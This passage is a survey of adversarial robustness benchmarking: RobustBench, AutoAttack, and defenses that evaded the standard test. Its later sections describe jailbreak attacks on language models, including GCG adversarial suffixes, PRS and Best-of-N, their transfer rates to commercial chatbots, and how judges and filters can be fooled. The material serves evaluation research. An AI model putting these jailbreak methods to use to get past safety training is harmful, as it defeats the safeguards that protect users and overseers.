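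Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to run one strong baseline attack on every entry and to accept outside evaluations as well. RobustBench fixes the threat models. The ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 has a second leaderboard with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. These limits are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. The attacker has full white-box access. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions, which imitate natural changes to images. These involve no attacker and report average accuracy.

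RobustBench needed extra rules for ImageNet. AutoAttack takes too much computation to run on all 50,000 images in the validation set, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and published the list. Classifiers may also process images at different resolutions, which gives the attacker more or fewer values to change. RobustBench treats resolution as part of the classifier's design and applies the same perturbation limit to every classifier.

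To enter a defense, its inventors need a public paper and a checkpoint, the file that holds the trained network's weights. They can send the checkpoint privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, so the published score doesn't come from people who want the defense to succeed. Inventors who have run AutoAttack on their own can get a temporary listing without a checkpoint, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may later remove it.

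Sharing checkpoints also makes clear which network was tested. Two copies trained with the same method can differ, so it is hard to compare attacks that different teams ran on their own copies. With the inventors' permission, the maintainers put many of the checkpoints into a public collection called the Model Zoo. It had more than 80 networks in 2021, and users can load any of them with two lines of code.

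Croce and colleagues created the Model Zoo partly because people usually tested new attacks on the same two defenses, one of them the network of Mądry and colleagues. By 2021, the best attack on that network was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best, or three images out of 10,000. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks were already overfitted to these two defenses, and they wanted people to test new attacks on a wider range.

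The leaderboard shows two robust accuracies for each entry. The first is AutoAttack's result, and the second is the best known figure, the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including attacks from outside the benchmark. AutoAttack makes the entries comparable, and the best known figure lets the benchmark include adaptive attacks, since anyone who designs a stronger attack for a particular defense can lower that defense's figure.

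At first, the second column changed very little for the top entries. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier in 2021 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 66.56%, and the next two entries had gaps of 0.01 and 0.06 points. But those lower figures came from the defenses' own inventors, who had added one additional general-purpose attack to AutoAttack. The close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if an outside team had tried and failed to break these particular networks.

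### The exclusions and the reliability flag

RobustBench does not accept every kind of defense. Its maintainers exclude three kinds of classifier that standard attacks cannot test reliably:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input. Attacks that use no gradients are usually weaker, and the workaround for rounding is hard to standardize.
- Classifiers with random components. Averaging the gradient over many runs often helps but, as Tramèr and colleagues found, is not always enough. The meaning of robust accuracy also becomes less clear when the same image can be right in one run and wrong in the next.
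- Classifiers that run an optimization loop on each image before answering. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of the loop, which is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The second exclusion is stricter than the 2020 survey, which concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomized defenses.

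Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defense. The maintainers promised to lift them if someone developed a reliable standard test. They preferred a leaderboard with trustworthy scores to one that accepted every defense but might greatly overstate the robustness of some. AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench therefore comes from classifiers that the maintainers selected partly because AutoAttack could test them.

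AutoAttack can give misleading results even for a classifier that follows all three rules. The main example is k-winners-take-all, a defense in which each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Because attackers had defeated earlier defenses by approximating the hidden gradients, Xiao and colleagues tried to make the gradient undefined at a great many points.

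Suppose a layer produces the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and k is 2. The layer passes on 5.00 and 3.01 and sets the others to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the layer passes on that value instead of the second. The two values are almost equal, but the next layer multiplies them by different weights, so its output can jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer, even a small change to the input almost always changes which values the layer passes on. The jumps are much rarer when the network's weights change, which is why ordinary training still works.

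Xiao and colleagues tested the defense with PGD and several other white-box attacks, and it did better than ordinary networks every time. They also argued that attackers had no smooth approximation of the network to use in its place. But these tests and this argument only addressed how hard it was to find adversarial examples using gradients. Robust accuracy depends on whether adversarial examples exist, so those that are hard to find count as much as any others.

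The published robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop, on images that had survived all the gradient-based attacks, which was a known sign of a malfunctioning attack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.40%. A hand-built attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%, which suggests that even 7.40% was too high.

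Because of this case, AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) after the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard marks such an entry as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers run further attacks on it and invite others to do the same. In 2021, k-winners-take-all was the only entry with this mark.

The flag compares the attacks' results, so it can detect only failures that make those results differ. If a defense misled the gradient-based attacks and also stopped Square Attack, its score would be too high and the flag would give no warning.

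### Why researchers adopted the test

One reason is that AutoAttack takes far less work than a tailored attack. For each of their thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the source code, worked out what might be wrong, and then built and revised an attack, usually with a new loss. AutoAttack needs only computer time, about as much as the inventors in the survey had typically spent on their own tests. On a single graphics processor of the time, the full evaluation took 11.8 hours for one CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet classifier. Running the leaderboard also costs little. In 2021, the maintainers used their universities' computers for the evaluations and paid two dollars a month to store the networks.

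The results are also easy to reproduce. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four different random seeds on each of four classifiers. The standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points, which is less than two images out of 10,000. Differences between software versions changed the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, so the maintainers also fixed which versions to use.

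*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains AutoAttack's popularity as a response to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. AutoAttack automates much of their advice, such as using diverse attacks, but it does not adapt the attack to the defense, which is the part that needs an expert.

Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that anyone could automate the tailoring of attacks to individual defenses, but their findings help explain why a ready-made package was so useful. They broke all thirteen defenses they studied with well-known tools and concluded that the problem with existing evaluations was "methodological rather than technical". The defenses' designers already had strong attacks but were using them badly. A package with fixed settings prevents some common mistakes, such as a poor step size or reliance on a single loss, though it can't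 supply the insight needed to tailor an attack.

RobustBench added a leaderboard that compared defenses. A researcher who ran AutoAttack on a new classifier could immediately see where it would rank, and reviewers could check the claim against the same leaderboard. By the end of 2021, other researchers were already citing RobustBench as the record of the state of the art and using its Model Zoo to test new attacks.

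### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench is still the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and it still uses AutoAttack. The maintainers had said in 2021 that they would switch to another parameter-free attack if one proved consistently stronger at a similar cost. Bunzel counted 186 defended models on the four leaderboards that involve an attacker, which had 101 entries in 2021:

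| Leaderboard | Entries in 2021 | Defended models in 2026 | Top model, unaltered images | Top model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four top models use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues (2024) that modifies a network after training. Their robustness somewhat reduces their accuracy on unaltered images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of these images right, about six points more than the top model on the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

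Because the test has stayed the same, the scores show how slowly defenses have improved. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, the best robust accuracy was about 60% in the 2020 survey, 67% in 2021 and 71% in 2023. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 74% with a network trained on 300 million artificial images. They used a PGD attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack to study how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data, and used AutoAttack to measure their final results. The PGD attack tends to give accuracies about one point higher.

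They also predicted that larger networks and more data would never raise the score much above 90%, partly because some of the altered images no longer fit their labels. They estimated that even reaching that level with existing methods would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors about 3,000 years.

The competition has since slowed. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, and the image collections have not changed for years. But researchers still use AutoAttack in new papers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports results for several older attacks and for AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* also calls AutoAttack the standard tool.

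Some of these papers use AutoAttack or RobustBench to study questions other than how to build better defenses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses AutoAttack to measure robustness in a study of how networks leak their training data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used the RobustBench leaderboard to choose models for an experiment on human vision. They created images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. They also tested 17 other highly ranked RobustBench models on the same images. On average, these models agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

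## Where did the standard test fall short for image classifiers?

Once a test becomes standard, people can design for it, even unintentionally. Croce and colleagues opened RobustBench to outside attacks partly to keep new defenses from adapting to AutoAttack. Several later defenses scored well under AutoAttack but failed against attacks tailored to them. Most were kinds of classifier that RobustBench excludes, but at least one appears to follow all its rules.

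### Defenses that optimize at test time

One kind of defense that RobustBench excludes runs an optimization loop on every image. The loop usually alters the image to undo any changes an attacker may have made, though it can also adjust the network's internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10, nearly all with the usual limit of 8/255. The robustness originally reported was too high for all nine, and for four of them robust accuracy fell by more than half in the retest.

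Five of the nine start from a network that is already robust. None of the five improved on that network:

| What the defense does | Published robust accuracy | Retested | Same network without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the network's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
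| Alters the image until a second network takes it for a clean one | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alters the image to restore structure found in natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

All nine defenses also slowed down classification, by factors of 2 to 518.

Some of the errors came partly from how people used AutoAttack. Attacking the full defense is difficult, so inventors often attacked the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. But when AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image by default. Against a robust network, it fails on more than half of the images, so most of the images in these tests were unaltered, and the defense got credit for classifying them correctly.

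Images transferred from AutoAttack left the defense with the differential equation at 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues then transferred images from Auto-PGD, including some that had raised the loss without fooling the original network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. For the last defense in the table, its inventors had measured 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under a single older attack. An ensemble of strong attacks should not leave higher accuracy than one simple attack, so this was a sign that something was wrong.

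RobustBench's reliability flag can miss a failure, as with the defense that raises a network's confidence in its first answer. Raising confidence hardly ever changes the answer, so this defense cannot add real robustness. But it flattens the scores around each image, which hampers both gradient-based attacks and Square Attack because they rely on those scores. Comparing their results may therefore not reveal the failure. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, left 66.6% accuracy with or without the defense.

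The best attack differed from one defense to the next, and Croce, Gowal and their co-workers could not find a standard procedure for the whole group, so they offered recommendations instead. Their finding supports RobustBench's decision to exclude these defenses.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A 2024 defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" had more evidence to support it. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds the copies into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. An operation called CrossMax then combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each class across the layers, and takes the third-highest resulting score for each class. The inventors meant this to be harder to manipulate than an average.

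They also had an argument that did not depend on AutoAttack. When an attack targeting "cat" started from a blank image and could change it without limit, it produced cat-like features. Many robust networks behave this way, and the result suggested that attacks could optimize against the defense properly.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, but two existing checks suggested that these figures were too high. A plot of the loss around an image showed large spikes, which make gradients unreliable. For the other check, the team rebuilt the network's final layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

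Their own attack started from ordinary PGD and added one change after another. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

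Combining this attack with another group's separately designed attack reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from only 100 images, with a standard deviation of up to about two and a half points over ten runs, but the difference from AutoAttack's results is far larger. Zhang and colleagues used no new techniques. The largest single gain came from noticing that CrossMax was masking the gradients and removing it while computing the attack.

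Tailored attacks can also go wrong. The first version of the paper gave incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. An attack that exceeds the limit can push the measured accuracy below the true value, so the result is no longer an upper bound. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images and tested them with a separate program. AutoAttack has a practical advantage because many people run the same code, so a bug like this is unlikely to last.

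Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested classifiers that combine several networks at random. AutoAttack was very effective against them, even when the networks differed enough to defeat ordinary PGD.

### Dummy classes

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an altered image the same label as the original, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that requiring the same label is too strict. They give every class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. Training steers unaltered images mainly towards the real class and altered ones mainly towards its partner. If the network picks a dummy class, the defense answers with the corresponding real class.

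In their tests, dummy classes raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%, though the two don't usually improve together.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that the second improvement was an illusion. AutoAttack tries to push any other output above that of the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat gives scores of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". If the attack raises "dummy cat" to 5, it has reached its goal, but the defense still answers "cat". With K real classes, and K + y as the partner of the correct class y, a real success requires

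max( z_y, z_{K+y} ) < highest score among all other outputs

Yu and colleagues therefore attack both outputs at once, using the loss

w · CE(y) + (1 − w) · CE(K + y), where w = 1 / (1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_{K+y}) ))

CE is cross-entropy, computed on rescaled logits to avoid rounding errors. The constant c controls how sharply the attack switches between the two outputs. With c = 2, the original scores of 4 and 3 give w = 0.88, so the attack concentrates on "cat". If "dummy cat" instead scores one point higher than "cat", w falls to 0.12 and the attack concentrates on "dummy cat".

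The next table sets these results beside the original ones for three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

In every case, the dummy classes seem to have made the network less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have. On the first network, the new attack beat AutoAttack's final result after three iterations.

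Yu and colleagues describe this kind of defense as deliberately exploiting a weakness in the standard test. Wang and colleagues' paper suggests a more innocent explanation. They first tried a version that sent all unaltered images to the real classes and all adversarial examples to the dummies. It did extremely well against PGD but very badly against AutoAttack, so they concluded that it had overfitted to PGD and adopted a less rigid version that AutoAttack could not break. Choosing designs this way favours any design that AutoAttack cannot break, including one that merely exploits a weakness in AutoAttack, so defenses can come to fit the test even if nobody tries to cheat.

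This case is also the most awkward for RobustBench's rules, because the network appears to qualify. It has usable gradients, no random components and no optimization loop. Merging each pair of outputs into one before running AutoAttack, keeping the larger score, would have made the attack's losses measure the right thing. But someone has to notice that the outputs need merging, and AutoAttack has no settings to tune that would prompt them to check.

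### Detectable changes and unrealistic settings

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that changes of 8/255 are so large that a simple detector could catch them, which would make the attack mostly harmless in practice. To detect altered images, they apply a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into repeating patterns of different sizes, and train a standard classifier on the result. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the network and escapes the detector.

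On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught every altered image. Two older attacks that search for very small changes also fooled the network every time, and the detector missed 42.67% of one attack's images and 53.33% of the other's. Higher resolution made AutoAttack easier to detect. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels wide, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4.33% at 64 pixels.

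These results reflect the size of the changes more than AutoAttack itself, since the same detector also caught every image from ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The network had no robust training, so much smaller changes would often have been enough to fool it. AutoAttack isn't rewarded for making smaller changes, because any change within the limit counts equally. FAB does look for small changes, but it runs only on images that survive Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD broke 99.27% of the images in this experiment, so there were probably almost none left for FAB. The networks that RobustBench ranks are much harder to fool with small changes.

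A stronger reply is that an attacker who knows about a detector can attack it too, and Lorenz and colleagues used attacks that did not target theirs. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, had already tested a different defense with a built-in detector. It kept 77.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 26.87% under attacks chosen for it. Against another detector, a relatively weak attack worked best because it did not produce suspiciously high confidence in the network. These results don't show that the Fourier detector would fail, but they do show that a detector's success against a standard attack is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who is trying to avoid it.

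The criticism of the settings is fairer, and Carlini and colleagues had already conceded in their 2019 guidelines that limits of this kind don't match real threats well. AutoAttack is also a poor tool for comparing non-robust models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, repeats the objections of Lorenz and colleagues and adds that AutoAttack pushed nearly all non-robust models below 10% accuracy. The study instead used the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which leave larger differences between these models. That is reasonable for ranking them, but a good score under those attacks is not evidence of security.

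### Automating the choice of attacks

Tramèr and colleagues had said that tailoring attacks could not be automated. Yao and colleagues used a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack, or A3, to test how much of the work could be automated. They had noticed that experts usually build tailored attacks from familiar parts. So they gave the tool a stock of attack algorithms, loss functions and ways to make a network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing a layer's gradient with an approximation.

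A3 first looks for useful changes to the network, testing each with Auto-PGD. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. Next it searches for another attack to use on the images the first attack failed on. It normally stops after three attacks. An altered image counts only if it fools the unmodified defense.

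On 10 of 24 defenses, A3 lowered robust accuracy by between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack. Its results depended heavily on the amount of computation. On an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all, tested at 4/255, robust accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under A3, but A3 lowered it to 17.70% when Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack. That search took about 26 hours and the resulting attack another 38, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack.

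Human experts still did better in some cases. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of two of the same defenses to 0.16% and 0%, while A3 reduced it to 2.31% and 3.07%. However, Yao and colleagues had deliberately withheld from A3 the attack that experts used on the first defense. A3 did better on the defense with the detector, reducing accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% for the inventors' own tailored attack combined with black-box attacks. A program can automate much of the trial and error, but it can only combine parts that someone has supplied, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep inventing new ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do more of this work by writing attack code for each defense.

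Other researchers have automated the construction of a fixed ensemble. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, present AutoAE, which starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

(additional images broken) / (iterations used)

Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 100 iterations, attack B breaks 30 in 50, and 15 images are broken by both. B breaks 0.6 images per iteration and A only 0.4, so AutoAE picks B first. A would then add 25 new images, or 0.25 per iteration, so AutoAE might next pick a third attack that breaks different images. An attack's contribution never increases as the ensemble grows. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of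 iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble.

They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ changes and one for ℓ₂ changes, using two fairly weak networks, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defenses. In 29 cases, accuracy under attack fell below the best known figure, but mostly by a tiny amount. The top CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit went from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.53%, and the largest drop among the 20 models on that leaderboard was 0.46 points. The largest drop overall was 3.28 points, on an ℓ₂ model.

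Liu and colleagues also report that an ensemble built specifically for that top model left only 46.3%. If the result is right, choosing differently among the same general-purpose attacks lowered the figure by 20 points, on a kind of network where other attacks differ by fractions of a point. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Where the minimal test works

The automated searches are some of the best evidence in AutoAttack's favour. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, A3 never beat AutoAttack by more than 0.08 points, although it gained far more on other defenses. AutoAE's results on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard were similar. These searches used many of the same attacks as AutoAttack, so they could share a blind spot, but they had far more freedom to exploit any weakness. For a conventional network made robust by adversarial training,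 AutoAttack's score is therefore probably close to what a much longer search with known methods would find.

For a defense that gets its robustness in some other way, a good score is only a reason to continue testing. Croce, Gowal and their co-workers recommend attacking the complete defense, trying several black-box attacks, and always attempting an attack designed for that defense. If the tailored attack does no better than the general ones, the evaluator has probably built it badly.

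The attacks can fail even on networks with a conventional design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found extreme gradient masking in networks with no component that obviously blocks gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on networks that read ballots, found the same problem with Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, one of AutoAttack's four components. The attack could not reduce a small network's accuracy to zero even when it could change every pixel to any value.

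## Why is a standard attack harder to build for language models?

AutoAttack needs no tuning partly because image tests settle most of the difficult questions before the attack starts. The attacker knows how far each pixel value may move, which label is correct and how the network's scores respond to small changes. People who test language models have to settle these questions themselves, and often can't:

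| What AutoAttack relies on | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A limited set of changes | No colour value may move by more than, say, 8 levels | The attacker may type anything |
| A known correct answer | The dataset supplies the label | A judge decides whether an answer is harmful |
| A loss that tracks success | The loss compares the correct class with its rivals | The usual loss covers only the first words of the answer |
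| A cheap, strong search | Thousands of passes through a fairly small network | Often hundreds of thousands of passes through a large one |
| A deterministic model | RobustBench excludes random components | The same request can get different answers |
| Full access | The attacker has the weights and gradients | Many of the strongest models show only their output |
| A single model | The attacker can compute gradients through the whole defense | Separate filters may check the input and the output |

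### No agreed limit and no correct label

AutoAttack depends on the limit ε. Croce and Hein could fix its constants in advance partly because they scaled its steps to ε, which is specified in every threat model. Text has no equivalent, because there is no common scale for comparing the changes an attacker might make, such as adding a few odd characters, retelling the request as a story or spreading it over a long conversation. Rando and colleagues point out that in some threat models the attacker can even fine-tune the model.

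An image test checks whether a small change to a labeled image alters the model's correct answer. Jailbreak tests have no such label, so people first have to agree on what the model should refuse, and developers make different choices. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some benchmarks treat copyright compliance as a security property. On such a benchmark, a model whose developer allows long quotations from books would look less robust, even if attacks had no effect on it.

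People who agree that a request is harmful may still disagree about whether the answer is. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A judge that looks for useful instructions would not count some of those answers as harmful. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first measures whether the model still refuses under attack, while the second also depends on how much the model knows.

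### A loss for the first few words

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, searches for a suffix to append to a harmful request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, needed a loss that the search could reduce. They could have specified a complete harmful answer, but a model might comply in many other ways, and every request would need its own answer. Instead, they specified only an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If t₁ to t_H are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that opening, the loss is

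L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request + suffix)

The idea is that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably continue with the harmful content.

AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio turns positive as soon as the attack succeeds, but GCG's loss has no threshold that marks success. A model may produce the agreeable opening that the loss rewards and then refuse, or it may comply in words that the loss doesn't reward. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues found that the attack quickly made the desired opening likely on Google's Gemma-7b, but the model often refused immediately afterwards.

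Zou and colleagues knew that the proxy could fail. If the target were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that led the model to agree but then ignore the request and do something harmless. The loss would be low even though the attack had failed. They therefore made the target opening restate the request. This makes the failure less likely, but the loss still doesn't measure the rest of the answer.

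### The cost of searching through text

Text also makes the search itself harder. PGD can move every pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. GCG uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements might help. At each step, it does the following:

1. It lists the 256 most promising replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens, or 5,120 in total.
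2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each resulting text, because the estimates are unreliable for changes this large.
3. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss, so only one token changes.

A standard GCG run has 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations for one short suffix. AutoAttack uses at most about 7,800 forward passes per image, and its average is lower. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* counted 47.1 million forward passes and 11.7 million backward passes for AutoAttack on the classifier by Carmon and colleagues, which ranked first in the 2020 survey. That is about 4,700 forward and 1,200 backward passes for each of the 10,000 test images. GCG therefore uses over 50 times as many forward passes per request as AutoAttack used per image. Each pass also takes far more computation, because even small language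 models usually have billions of parameters.

AutoAttack itself requires a lot of computation by the standards of image research. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that it takes up to 100 times as much computation as a 20-step PGD attack and describes it as infeasible for people with limited computing resources.

A standard attack is harder to build for language models because gradients guide a search over text much less well than a search over images, even when there are far fewer inputs to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, compared with 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around one CIFAR-10 photograph.

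GCG often fails, even though it takes a lot of compute. Boreiko and colleagues ran it on ten models with 300 harmful requests, and its average success rate was 28%. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, it was 1%. They also tried PRS, which puts the request into a handwritten template and then looks for a suffix by random search, the method behind Square Attack. PRS succeeded on 89% of requests on average and on 95% for Llama 3.2 1B. If that model had been tested with GCG alone, it would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

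Strong white-box attacks on images can generally break an undefended network of any size completely. If a standard attack fails on an image classifier, that is at least some evidence that the defense works. GCG's failure on a language model is much weaker evidence that a defense works.

### Judges under optimization

A more powerful search can also find mistakes in the judge, as well as weaknesses in the model. Estimates of how often judges are wrong vary. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and found that the judge from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, was right 92% of the time. It wrongly accepted 4% of failed attacks and missed 18% of successful ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on some outputs from Llama 3.1 8B.

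The two studies used different samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human labels for 6,642 outputs that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The accuracy tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The near-chance results therefore describe the judges' accuracy on these difficult cases, not on all outputs.

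However, the remaining difficult cases matter most for measuring attacks, because an attack that makes many attempts similarly discards refusals until the judge accepts an output. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 independent failures and over 99.99% after 10,000.

Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the characters in a request and keeps trying, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the study. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automatic judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of accepted outputs that people confirmed as harmful.

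Some attacks exploit the judge more directly, such as GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the search. This avoids relying on an agreeable opening, but the search then favours any text that raises the score, even if the judge is wrong. None of the attacks in the study was designed to fool a judge. Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

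Using several judges has limited benefit because on some behaviors, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Collecting several accepted outputs for each request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more. Keeping only the 41 easiest-to-judge behaviors also raised average accuracy, but only to 70%, and a benchmark limited to them would leave out harms that are harder to recognize.

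False successes also weaken the case for attack ensembles. Adding an attack to a language model test may reveal new jailbreaks, but it also gives the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success, and either one raises the combined success rate.

### Randomness, access and filters

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Evaluators can make the model choose the most likely token every time, as Boreiko and colleagues did. But this makes attacks harder, because none can succeed by chance, and it may not match how people use the model. The team also found that small numerical differences from generating answers in batches, in a common low-precision number format, could greatly reduce the success of attacks that search for suffixes.

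Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, and Square Attack needs the scores for each class. Many commercial chatbots provide neither. Researchers can run GCG on open models and try the resulting suffixes on a closed one, but the result depends partly on how similar the models are. Zou and colleagues tried four suffixes on 388 harmful requests. At least one worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models might have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The low figure for Claude 2 could therefore mean that it was more robust or that it was less like Vicuna.

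Closed models also make results hard to reproduce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves these models out because companies often change or withdraw them without notice, and sending harmful requests frequently got accounts suspended.

Finally, the model may be only one part of the system. A company can add a filter that blocks suspicious requests and another that replaces harmful answers with a refusal. An attacker usually can't compute a gradient through the whole system, because the model picks discrete tokens and the attacker may see only whether a filter blocked the text. A language model benchmark that excluded such systems, as RobustBench excludes classifiers that block gradients, would leave out many systems people use.

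### A limit based on fluency

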